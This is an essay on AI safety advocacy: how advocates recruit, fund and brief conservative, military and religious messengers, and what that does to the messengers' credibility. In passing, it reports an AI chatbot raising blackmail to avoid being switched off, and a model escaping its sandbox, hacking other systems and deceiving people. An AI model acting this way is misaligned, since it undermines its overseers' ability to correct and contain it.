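# Recruiting Unexpected Messengers on AI Risk and the Problem of Authenticity

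## Unexpected messengers and the ways of cultivating them

An unexpected messenger is a speaker whose known loyalties or profession would lead an audience to expect a different view, such as a Republican strategist who calls for regulation or a pastor who speaks about machine learning. Some of the people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe want more speakers of this kind, because conservatives, soldiers and religious believers often distrust the people who give the warning now. Advocates can look for such speakers, brief them, pay them or build organisations around them. But an unexpected messenger persuades largely by seeming to speak freely, and help from an interested party gives listeners a reason to doubt this. Perceived authenticity, the audience's belief that a speaker says what he or she thinks, can also differ from the speaker's actual sincerity.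 Audiences may disbelieve a paid speaker who is sincere and believe an unpaid one who is not.

### Who gives the warning, and who pays for it

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task. AI safety advocates think nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably follow human instructions and respect human values, a problem researchers call alignment. They fear that a system with its own goals could escape control and, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others want mandatory testing or more research funding.

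*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks this risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Washington Post reported that finding in April 2026, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. If both results are right, advocates will find it harder to make people care about the risk than to convince them it exists.

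Much of the money and many of the people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Some effective altruists came to put preventing human extinction ahead of most other causes, and a good number took safety jobs at the leading AI companies.

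The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement. She estimates that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried have together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used her research to argue that the money had produced an artificial public distrust of AI. That is a charge of astroturfing, which means passing off support organised by a sponsor as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of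 the risks.

According to the Post, the donors focused on elite institutions for most of the past decade and hardly on the public. The grants Open Philanthropy lists under *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* fit that description. They include $1,557,000 for the running costs of the research group Timaeus and $461,069 for a training organisation that places fellows in European technology policy.

Two other organisations matter for what follows. The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer, an AI news publication, discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. The Center does not accept the EA label, and NBC News' *MAGA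 and progressives unite to push back on big AI* quotes its statement that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. The Future of Life Institute has pushed for AI regulation for years and also makes grants, including $1.95 million to the *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* in July 2026. Its page *Our work* offers grants to "educate and engage" stakeholder groups and the general public.

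Since then, an AI company has also contributed money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan advocacy group that had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the group had passed to its election committees came from anonymous donors. By October 2026, the safety side was a major funding force in the midterm elections, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Its best-known opponent, the pro-industry committee Leading the Future, reported no new donations for the quarter.

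A messenger who takes money from these sources can therefore draw suspicion from both the right and critics of the AI industry. Many on the right regard effective altruism as a left-wing project. Some critics of the industry think the movement has grown too close to the companies it worries about, as Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

### What a conservative, an officer and a cleric bring

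In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers about their politics. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) reports that more than 98% of respondents did not call themselves conservative, a group that includes libertarians, centrists and people who refuse labels as well as people on the left. A 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, which Forlini cites, found that 70% of the movement leaned left. The difference between being on the left and not being conservative hardly matters for reaching Republicans, because almost nobody in AE Studio's sample could speak to them as a fellow conservative.

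The political climate has since made this worse. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military with "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology dangerous. A safety researcher who talks to an officer today may have friends whom the officer's superiors have denounced by name.

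A conservative speaker starts without that handicap, and can also argue from premises that a researcher may not hold. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an example from mid-2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, wrote an open letter against it. She said she wanted light regulation but did not want companies to test their products on children. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors objected that the ban would take away the states' power to protect their citizens. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. Opposition from the left also mattered, but a Democrat or a Berkeley researcher could not have told Republican senators that they could oppose the ban and still be loyal to their own side.

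A military officer who has commanded troops or handled dangerous weapons can speak from experience about accidents, chains of command and equipment that does not work as intended. The standard reply to calls for caution is that the speaker does not care whether the United States loses to China, and that charge is hard to make against an officer. The nearest case in the early AI campaigns is a civilian, Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, who wrote that the country needed safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11". Military experience is relevant to whether an army should rely on a system it cannot control, but has little bearing on whether researchers will learn to control one.

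Clergy can speak about AI in moral terms, and they already have congregations to address. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI advocacy group, told Woolf that evangelical unease about AI comes from the belief that God made people in his own image and that nothing should supersede them. No technical report contains that argument, and it may matter more to a believer than all of them. Clergy can also reach other clergy. Jeff Grenell, for example, who was one of a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025, trains pastors for a living.

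But those ministers wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not to slow down. Grenell's own worry was that people would let AI do their thinking, which is a very different concern from extinction. Advocates who approach new messengers get the messengers' own reasons, and quite often their own conclusions. The more advocates want a particular message, the more tempted they are to do more than ask for it.

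### From finding to scripting

Cultivation here means any deliberate help that brings an unexpected messenger forward. It ranges from help so slight that the speaker may not notice it to help so extensive that the speaker does little except appear in public and lend their reputation.

**Finding.** An advocate can look for people who already agree and bring them attention through an invitation, an introduction to a reporter, or a share on social media. The speakers keep full control of what they say and when. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, complained that AI safety advocates were ignoring many potential allies on the right. One such ally is Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who by May 2026 had been warning his podcast audience about AI and jobs for more than a year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

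Advocates can spend a lot of money finding messengers who already agree with them without changing anyone's mind. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had already backed guardrails, according to Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The first advertisements featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Finding such messengers does change the mix of voices that the public hears. If three pastors in a hundred fear extinction from AI and an advocate puts those three on television, viewers will get a wrong idea of what pastors think, even though all three say what they believe.

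In a **briefing**, the advocate supplies facts and explanations, usually framed to suit the listener. The listener decides whether to believe them, whether to speak publicly, and in what words. AE Studio says that during 2024, in case Trump won the election, its staff pitched alignment to representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. They first explained that developers do not fully understand what happens inside their models, yet can predict how performance will grow as they add data and computing power. They then discussed security holes at the leading AI companies and Chinese theft of intellectual property, and left policy for last. According to AE Studio, once the Republicans understood the problem, they began to propose measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute or Pentagon preparations for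 human-level AI.

Much of AE Studio's appeal to Republicans came from its framing. It presented alignment as conservative in the plain sense of preserving what a civilisation has built, and also as a way to beat China, and said that none of this required slower progress. When Republicans asked what would solve the problem, its staff recommended a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with room for "neglected approaches". A footnote acknowledges that AE Studio itself works on such approaches and that its staff were at first reluctant to lobby for them. A briefing can therefore serve the briefer's interests even when the lawmaker receives nothing.

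The account is thin evidence that briefing works. AE Studio gives no count of meetings, names no lawmaker who changed position, and judges its own success. The account is more useful on authenticity, though a little uncomfortable to read. AE Studio's staff credited their reception to having approached Republicans "as authentically in-group", warned others against feigning allegiance, and concluded that the field needed "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)".

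Two years later, the pitch has a mixed record. AE Studio had hoped that Trump would be sympathetic, but his officials later campaigned against effective altruism. In May 2026, however, more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter to him through Humans First, a conservative group that Center for AI Safety staff started. The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models before release. That is far more regulation than AE Studio had told Republicans they would need, and there is no evidence that its briefings led to the letter.

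**Convening.** An advocate who convenes a meeting supplies the room, the guest list and often a draft text, while the guests choose whether to come, what to argue for and whether to sign. In January 2026 about 90 political and civic leaders met at a New Orleans hotel, and their meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Verge, says that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was a host and had courted one conservative guest at a private meeting in Manhattan beforehand. Even The Dossier grants that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed, did not get their opinions from the organisers.

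Meetings like this produce coordination, meaning that speakers agree with each other or with organisers on what to say or when to say it, with or without payment. Some advocates want less of it. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "supportive non-coordination", in which everyone works honestly on what they believe in, and nobody pretends to be a conservative or makes conservatives pretend to be anything else.

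**Training.** Trainees learn how to find a story in a research paper and which words to avoid, but in principle they still choose their own subject and conclusion. The Frame Fellowship, which ended its eight-week programme with an event in Berkeley in spring 2026, supported about a dozen experienced video creators, including former climate activists and someone who had recently moved from BookTok, the part of TikTok that discusses novels. Its only condition was that 60% of a fellow's content during the eight weeks deal with AI's effects on society. A video about automation at work counted as much as one about extinction, and the rule did not prescribe an opinion. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women and reaches across the African diaspora, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

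The coaching leaned toward blunt language. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, told the fellows to forget terms like "recursive self-improvement". He said he tries telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, described a video about research by Anthropic, whose chatbot had raised the option of blackmailing people to avoid being switched off. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the paper. It then drew 10 million views. Creators could take this as a reason to write more clearly or to sound more alarming.

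Sponsorship is money or other material support from an interested party to a messenger or the messenger's organisation. The messenger decides whether to accept and, depending on the terms, how much control over the content to keep. The first benefit to the sponsor is reach. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 content projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. That is $1.2 million a year, less than its one grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

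Most of these creators are science educators or people who already post about AI, so few of them are unexpected messengers in the strict sense. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, comes close because a group that fears extinction from AI paid for an episode on his channel, though he somewhat doubts that risk. He told the Post that he takes all views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. His doubt could be read as proof that the money did not buy his opinion, but it also raises the question of what his viewers took the sponsored episode to mean.

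Green spoke openly about the deal. Disclosure like this, by the messenger or the sponsor, differs from exposure by someone else, usually a journalist or an opponent. The other side of the AI debate provided an example of exposure within weeks. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had used outside vendors to cultivate left-of-centre lifestyle and family influencers without disclosing the source of the money. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against the big technology companies, capitalised on the report.

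**Founding an organisation.** An advocate can supply an organisation's start-up money, staff, legal form and name instead of paying for a video or a speech. The organisation's head then decides the daily message and can hire others, but depends on whoever renews the funding. Steinhauser's career shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether an insider was hired or acted on their own initiative. He helped organise the early Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and ran campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and Representatives Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul. In March 2024 he and Beall launched Americans for AI Safety, which Beall believed to be the first political committee of its kind. When VentureBeat asked whether effective altruist organisations would pay for it, Beall said he had secured initial investments and expected "a diverse group of funders".

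In June 2025 Steinhauser founded the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit that he still leads. It opened with a six-figure advertising campaign that had different messages for different political audiences. *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), a report in The Hill reposted by QOSHE, describes one ad that used a clip of the Republican senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Cruz was then the leading defender of the ban on state AI laws, which made him an unexpected and unwilling messenger. The Alliance went on to oppose both the ban and Trump's executive order of December 2025 on the same subject. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs lost partly to AI. Steinhauser (2025) also made the case to conservatives directly in *AI Is the Issue of Our Time*, a column for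 the conservative site Townhall that called on Silicon Valley's sceptics to unite and rally the public.

It is harder to establish who funds the Alliance. Wikipedia's article *Alliance for Secure AI* covers its campaigns and leadership but names no funder. American charities don't have to publish their donors, so this omission doesn't by itself make the Alliance a front group, an organisation whose name or presentation hides who controls or pays for it. The Alliance's name states its purpose, and its chief executive's past is public. But it remains unclear whether Steinhauser sought funding for views he already held or was recruited by funders looking for a Republican. He has since helped recruit a conservative messenger himself. He told Transformer that when staff of the Center for AI Safety asked around for someone to lead the conservative half of Humans First, he recommended the activist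 Amy Kremer, who got the job.

Scripting is the far end of the range, where the advocate supplies the words and the speaker decides only whether to say them. Joe Allen, a writer for Bannon's programme who helped to start Humans First, told NBC News that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. He may well be right, though a scripted speaker would say the same. Grenell's rule for pastors, that AI may write them an outline but never a manuscript, distinguishes briefing from scripting about as well as any definition.

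Milder forms of scripting are common and often involve no payment. Anyone who signs an open letter adopts somebody else's sentences. Steinhauser signed one in May 2026, together with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, whom The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists among the signatories. The Institute's $1.95 million grant, by contrast, was general support, which ordinarily lets the recipient choose its own words. Payment often comes with control over the message, but a listener who asks only who paid will miss unpaid speakers using someone else's text.

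## The argument for recruiting, training and funding them

Advocates of cultivating unexpected messengers rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some audiences discount what the present messengers tell them about AI risk.
2. Those audiences would believe speakers from their own side more.
3. Too few such speakers come forward without help.
4. Help does not destroy what makes them believable.

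All four are matters of degree. Advocates have little reason to build an organisation around a Republican if conservatives discount a Berkeley researcher's warning by only a tenth, but if they discount it by nine tenths, building one seems worthwhile despite almost any drawback.

### Whether conservatives discount the present messengers

The most direct evidence on AI comes from dial tests, focus groups in which people turn a dial to show their reactions to a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds that the research firm ran in July and August 2026. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

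Company heads are an odd test case, though, because they sell the product they warn about. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these executives, so the distrust extends well beyond the right. A safety researcher might do better or worse with the same conservatives, but Engagious does not report testing one.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) isolates the effect of suspected partisanship. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs. Some participants read a short message implying that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced the correction by 28% relative to a neutral control. The researchers used one online sample and one family of models, and people may respond differently to a lobbyist than to a chatbot. Still, the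 chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect. If the same is true of human advocates, conservatives will discount what a researcher says if they think the researcher is a Democrat, but they will still listen.

Neither finding measures how much conservatives discount what the actual AI safety community says. They probably do discount it, and the Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism can only have made them discount it more. Still, advocates are spending millions of dollars on an assumption that a fairly cheap survey experiment could test.

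### Whether they would believe their own side

The best evidence is about climate change. In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 online respondents a short appeal for cleaner energy (*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, 2019). About half read that climate change threatens national security, through migration and conflicts over land and water that could end in war. The rest read that it threatens the environment, through coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires.

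Within each half, the researchers randomly attributed the appeal to Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, military leaders, climate scientists or, as a baseline, unnamed "groups". Each of the ten versions had 178 to 192 readers. Respondents then rated the two threats on scales from 1 to 5. They used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their support for clean-energy laws and their agreement with several statements, such as that politics drives climate research or that human-caused climate change is a hoax.

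The table shows how far each source moved the average answer, compared with the same appeal from the unnamed groups.

| Respondents, question and appeal | Military leaders | Republican leaders | Democratic leaders | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: threat to national security (security appeal) | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Republicans: threat to the environment (environmental appeal) | +0.17 | +0.50 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
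| Republicans: politics drives the research (security appeal) | −0.61 | −0.96 | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| Republicans: politics drives the research (environmental appeal) | +0.38 | −0.12 | +0.59 | +0.44 |
| Republicans: support for laws (security appeal) | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| Republicans: support for laws (environmental appeal) | +0.16 | +0.51 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Democrats: threat to national security (security appeal) | +0.28 | −0.15 | −0.21 | +0.19 |
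| Democrats: threat to the environment (environmental appeal) | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Democrats: support for laws (security appeal) | +0.15 | +0.14 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Democrats: support for laws (environmental appeal) | +0.04 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Republicans did respond to their own leaders. After the environmental appeal, they rated the environmental threat half a point higher and agreed 0.60 points more that scientists have reached a consensus. After the security appeal, their view of the threat hardly changed, but they became much less inclined to think that politics drives the research. Military leaders raised Republicans' rating of the security threat the most, from a low starting point of 2.09.

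Some speakers had the opposite of the intended effect. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans moved 0.60 points towards calling human-caused climate change a hoax. Military leaders making the same appeal moved them 0.54 points the same way, so a general may persuade Republicans about security but little else. Across the whole sample, scientists who spoke about national security lowered support for clean-energy laws by 0.31 points and belief that the climate is changing by 0.41.

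Democrats' support for the laws had little room to rise because it was already above 6.4 out of 7 when the appeal named no source. The military was again the exception, with an environmental appeal that raised Democrats' rating of the threat to national security by 0.57 points.

These results are weaker than they look. Each version had fewer than 60 Republican readers on average. Bolsen and colleagues also accept shifts in either direction at the 10% level on a one-tailed test, so a source with no effect would pass about one time in five. Of the 56 comparisons among Republicans, about 11 would pass by chance alone, and 14 of the published coefficients do. This count is only a rough guide, because the same people answered every question. Under the usual two-tailed 5% test, only two clearly pass: the military's effect on the perceived security threat, and Republican leaders' effect on the belief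 that politics drives the research. Both are in the direction that advocates of unexpected messengers would predict.

Besides this experiment, Bolsen and colleagues cite two studies that support the idea. In one, Republicans backed a climate proposal more readily when Republican elites endorsed it. In the other, a message from Republican senators led Republicans to reject misinformation. The effect seems likely to be real for climate change, though smaller and less consistent than campaigners would like. In the experiment, Republican leaders who made the security appeal did no better than Democratic ones at raising support for new laws, which is usually what campaigners want.

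The advantage of an unexpected messenger may not carry over to AI. By 2018 climate change was among the most partisan subjects in American politics, so a Republican leader who warned about it was visibly breaking with the party. Bolsen and colleagues suggest that readers may take such a break as a sign of honesty. A Republican who warns about AI surprises people less, and by the same logic may gain less trust.

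No comparable experiment on AI risk appears to exist. The second Engagious round did, however, test describing a real event as an alternative to finding a better messenger. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

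This evidence is suggestive at best. The groups were small, the firm did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script too. It also names no client, which is awkward for advocates who may want to cite the research. But if the finding holds, a conservative speaker with nothing new to report may persuade conservatives less than a stranger with a good example. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates who mainly want guardrails may not need anyone to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

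### A shortage of voters or of leaders

Until recently, polls showed little sign that Republicans needed persuading. From 2021, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern.

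By 2026 liberals had become much more worried about AI than conservatives, whose level of concern had barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The partisan gap varies with the question. In March 2026, YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. That September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

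In a poll of 2,140 adults later that month, the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. But Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts support for this at about eight in ten adults.

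Republican voters are less alarmed about AI than Democrats, but more than half of them think it is moving too fast. A politician who said so would agree with most of the party's voters but would have to contradict President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Many of his supporters share that fear. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which Americans were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

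Ordinary regulation, then, seems to lack leaders willing to speak. Neither party has a strong reputation on the issue for a newcomer to overcome. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in one September poll, while 39% of adults in Labow's figures trusted neither party to handle AI well. The shortage of persuaded voters is greater for catastrophic risks, since fewer than a third of Republicans rate them as very serious.

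The two shortages call for different kinds of help. A video creator or a pastor can try to persuade voters. A senator who already agrees but fears a primary challenge gains little from a briefing on neural networks, and may gain more from the kind of advertising that Public First Action bought for Republican lawmakers.

Some conservatives speak up about AI without any help, though rarely about extinction. At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment caused by AI, and other speakers took on censorship and transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits.

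### Geoffrey Miller's talk and the dispute over it

One speaker there, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, did raise extinction. Miller, who describes himself as a conservative, gave a talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" to an audience that included officials and religious leaders. He later posted the text on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He thought it unwise to neglect conservative allies when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and many conservative leaders had already voiced worries about AI.

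Miller puts the chance of doom well above 50%, but spent only the opening of the talk on extinction because many listeners seem oddly unconcerned by it. The rest covered what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called for a global shutdown of work on superintelligence. He wanted the public to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Miller answered the objection about China by saying that the two countries were racing off a cliff, so each would gain by stopping.

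He said that the talk went well, that he got good questions, and that conservative media approached him several times. This shows that the audience was interested, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Kaj Sotala wrote on LessWrong that he had expected to endorse the post because he liked the idea of addressing conservatives in terms of their own values. But he thought the talk demonised people who build AI and much of the safety community. Miller had named "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the believers in a godlike AI. Sotala thought that anyone the talk persuaded would then dismiss the people who best understood the technical problem.

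Miller held his position. He answered that treaties and regulation would not be enough, that moral stigma was the main tool available, and that technical safety work often served to make AI companies look responsible. Their disagreement about conservatives was therefore partly a disagreement about safety research, since someone who thinks alignment research is the best hope will not want allies who despise it.

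Sotala also objected that Miller had said AI should not be a partisan issue and had then blamed it on liberals, which might lead liberals to conclude that they should support AI. Miller replied that he was fitting the argument to the audience. He would talk to conservatives about marriage and the dignity of work, and to liberals about inequality. Sotala accepted the principle but thought it did not require hostility. A speaker could tell conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots do to relationships. He also disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want their users' closest relationships to be with machines, though he later conceded that it roughly fitted xAI and Meta.

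Other commenters doubted that the alliance would last. One argued that Trump's movement follows him, so he could end its opposition to AI by changing his mind, and that the Catholic Church would be a steadier partner. Miller asked how many Trump supporters this critic had talked to about AI. That was a fair question, but it left open whether they would follow Trump if he changed his mind. A supporter of the alliance compared it to America's wartime pact with the Soviet Union, in which neither side had to like the other.

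Several people pointed out that Miller already belonged to the AI safety community. He was a real conservative, but his talk is weak evidence of how many others would come forward unaided. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, since speaking as though he did would be somewhat manipulative if he didn't. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades, now counted himself an agnostic, and did not object to modest genetic selection. He opposed contempt for religion and any enthusiasm for replacing humanity with machines. His position is coherent, but listeners would have gathered something a little different from the phrase "apostates to our faith", which no sponsor had to write for him.

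Some years earlier, a contributor to the same forum had argued for bringing more Republicans into effective altruism. The writer, who called the post highly speculative, guessed that fewer than 2% of active effective altruists were Republicans. AE Studio's later survey of the field's politics found a similar imbalance. The writer was mainly concerned with political power, since Republicans would run about half of future administrations and American presidents appoint people to the top several layers of government departments. The writer recommended looking for thoughtful Republicans who already accepted the movement's basic ideas, and advised against trying to appeal to Republicans at large without much more study, because a mistake might be hard to undo.

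Miller's approach is closer to the one the post warned against. It reaches more people than the cautious approach but gives less control over what they take away from it. The cautious approach produces few speakers, and those few may sound to other conservatives like effective altruists who happen to vote Republican.

### Whether recruiting one side polarises the issue

Sotala's fear is plausible. People look to party leaders when deciding what to support, so a cause that becomes identified with conservatives may lose liberals. But advocates of recruitment argue that if only liberals and academics warn about AI risk, conservatives will come to see it as a liberal cause, and that the best protection is to have trusted conservatives give the warning early.

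The recent polls fit the second story a little better. The gap between liberals and conservatives has widened since 2023 almost entirely because liberals became more worried, while conservative groups were also recruiting speakers. If those speakers made AI safety look like a right-wing cause, the effect on liberals was too small to stop a 19-point rise. But conservative worry did not rise. Recruitment may have prevented a fall or achieved nothing, and the polls don't show which.

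The climate experiment also gives recruiters some support. Republicans grew more suspicious when Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal. The same words from Republican leaders made Democrats slightly less sure that the climate was changing, by 0.22 points, and otherwise had little effect on them. However, Bolsen and colleagues gave every speaker the same text, which insulted no one. The experiment therefore supports adding a Republican to a shared message, but not writing a separate message that wins over one party by attacking the other.

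Miller's talk was a message of that second sort, and it shows the weakness of tailoring, because liberals were reading and arguing about the full text about a week after he gave it. A speaker who tells each side that the other is to blame can expect both to find out. Speakers can avoid this by using common ground, since both parties want AI under human control and workers protected. A conservative can argue for either in conservative terms without making enemies of people who vote differently. The polarisation risk seems to depend more on what recruits say than on which party they come from.

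### What help does to belief

None of this evidence shows whether cultivated messengers stay believable. Participants in the climate experiment read that a group of generals had issued a warning, but not that an environmental organisation had found the generals, briefed them or paid for their travel. The experiment therefore measured the effect of military speakers who appeared to have no backers.

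An advocate who funds a colonel or a pastor cannot count on listeners being equally ignorant. Those who learn about the money may ignore the speaker, which would mean the money was wasted, or they may react as Republicans did to the Democratic leaders' environmental appeal, which would make funding the speaker worse than doing nothing.

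## What sponsorship does to the value of a messenger's word

A listener who knows nothing about AI can still learn something when a retired general warns about it. Generals rarely give such warnings, and this one has no obvious motive other than believing the warning. So the listener infers that the general is convinced, and then that there are probably good reasons to be. If a group that wants people to hear the warning paid the general, it is less clear that the general is convinced, because the money is another reason to speak.

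The case for cultivating messengers depends on this loss being small, because its fourth premise is that messengers remain believable after receiving help. We can use some arithmetic to estimate how much a sensible listener should discount the word of a speaker who may have backers. Real audiences may discount it more or less than that, and only experiments can show which.

### Why a second reason weakens the first

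Under the discounting principle, people give one cause less credit for an event to the degree that other causes are present. The principle comes from attribution theory, the social psychology of how people explain behaviour. *When discounting fails* (Rosenfield and Stephan, 1977) traces it to the psychologist Harold Kelley, who also described the reverse, augmentation. When someone acts despite pressure not to, observers give more credit to whatever causes remain. Observers should therefore give more credit to conviction when a Republican calls for AI regulation against the party's line, and less if the Republican received a grant for saying so.

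Evidence against Kelley's account appeared within a few years. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff gave people 24 one-sentence events, such as Susan's $25 donation to a cancer research fund, and asked how likely it was that a given fact had contributed, such as the death of someone close to Susan from cancer. Mentioning a second possible reason, that Susan often gave to charity, changed the average probability by only 0.007 across 48 comparisons. But when people learned that one cause had definitely contributed, they lowered their estimate for the other in 44 of the 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff suggested that people stop looking for causes once they find a sufficient one.

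By analogy, news that a pastor's group has a donor might do little harm until someone shows that the donor got the pastor to speak. But the people in that experiment already knew both facts were true, whereas a listener has to guess whether the pastor has any conviction about AI.

A second experiment by Shaklee and Fischhoff comes closer to this. People judged how likely it was that a particular cause was present, such as whether a tennis player who lost her match had been weak from flu. When they knew of another cause, such as her opponent's especially good serve, they rated the first one less likely in 37 of 48 comparisons, by 0.09 on average. Similarly, knowing about a grant would probably make listeners a little less sure that a speaker believes what they say, even if nobody shows that the grant influenced the speaker.

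The discounting principle describes how someone explains an event. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, start from the fact that people are often targets of persuasion and know it. People learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them, and they use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. Their paper is about marketing, but voters also get plenty of practice at dealing with persuasion.

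Finding a surprising spokesperson is itself a tactic, which is awkward for advocates. A conservative who learns that a safety group recruited one Republican spokesperson may be warier of the next, even one nobody has approached.

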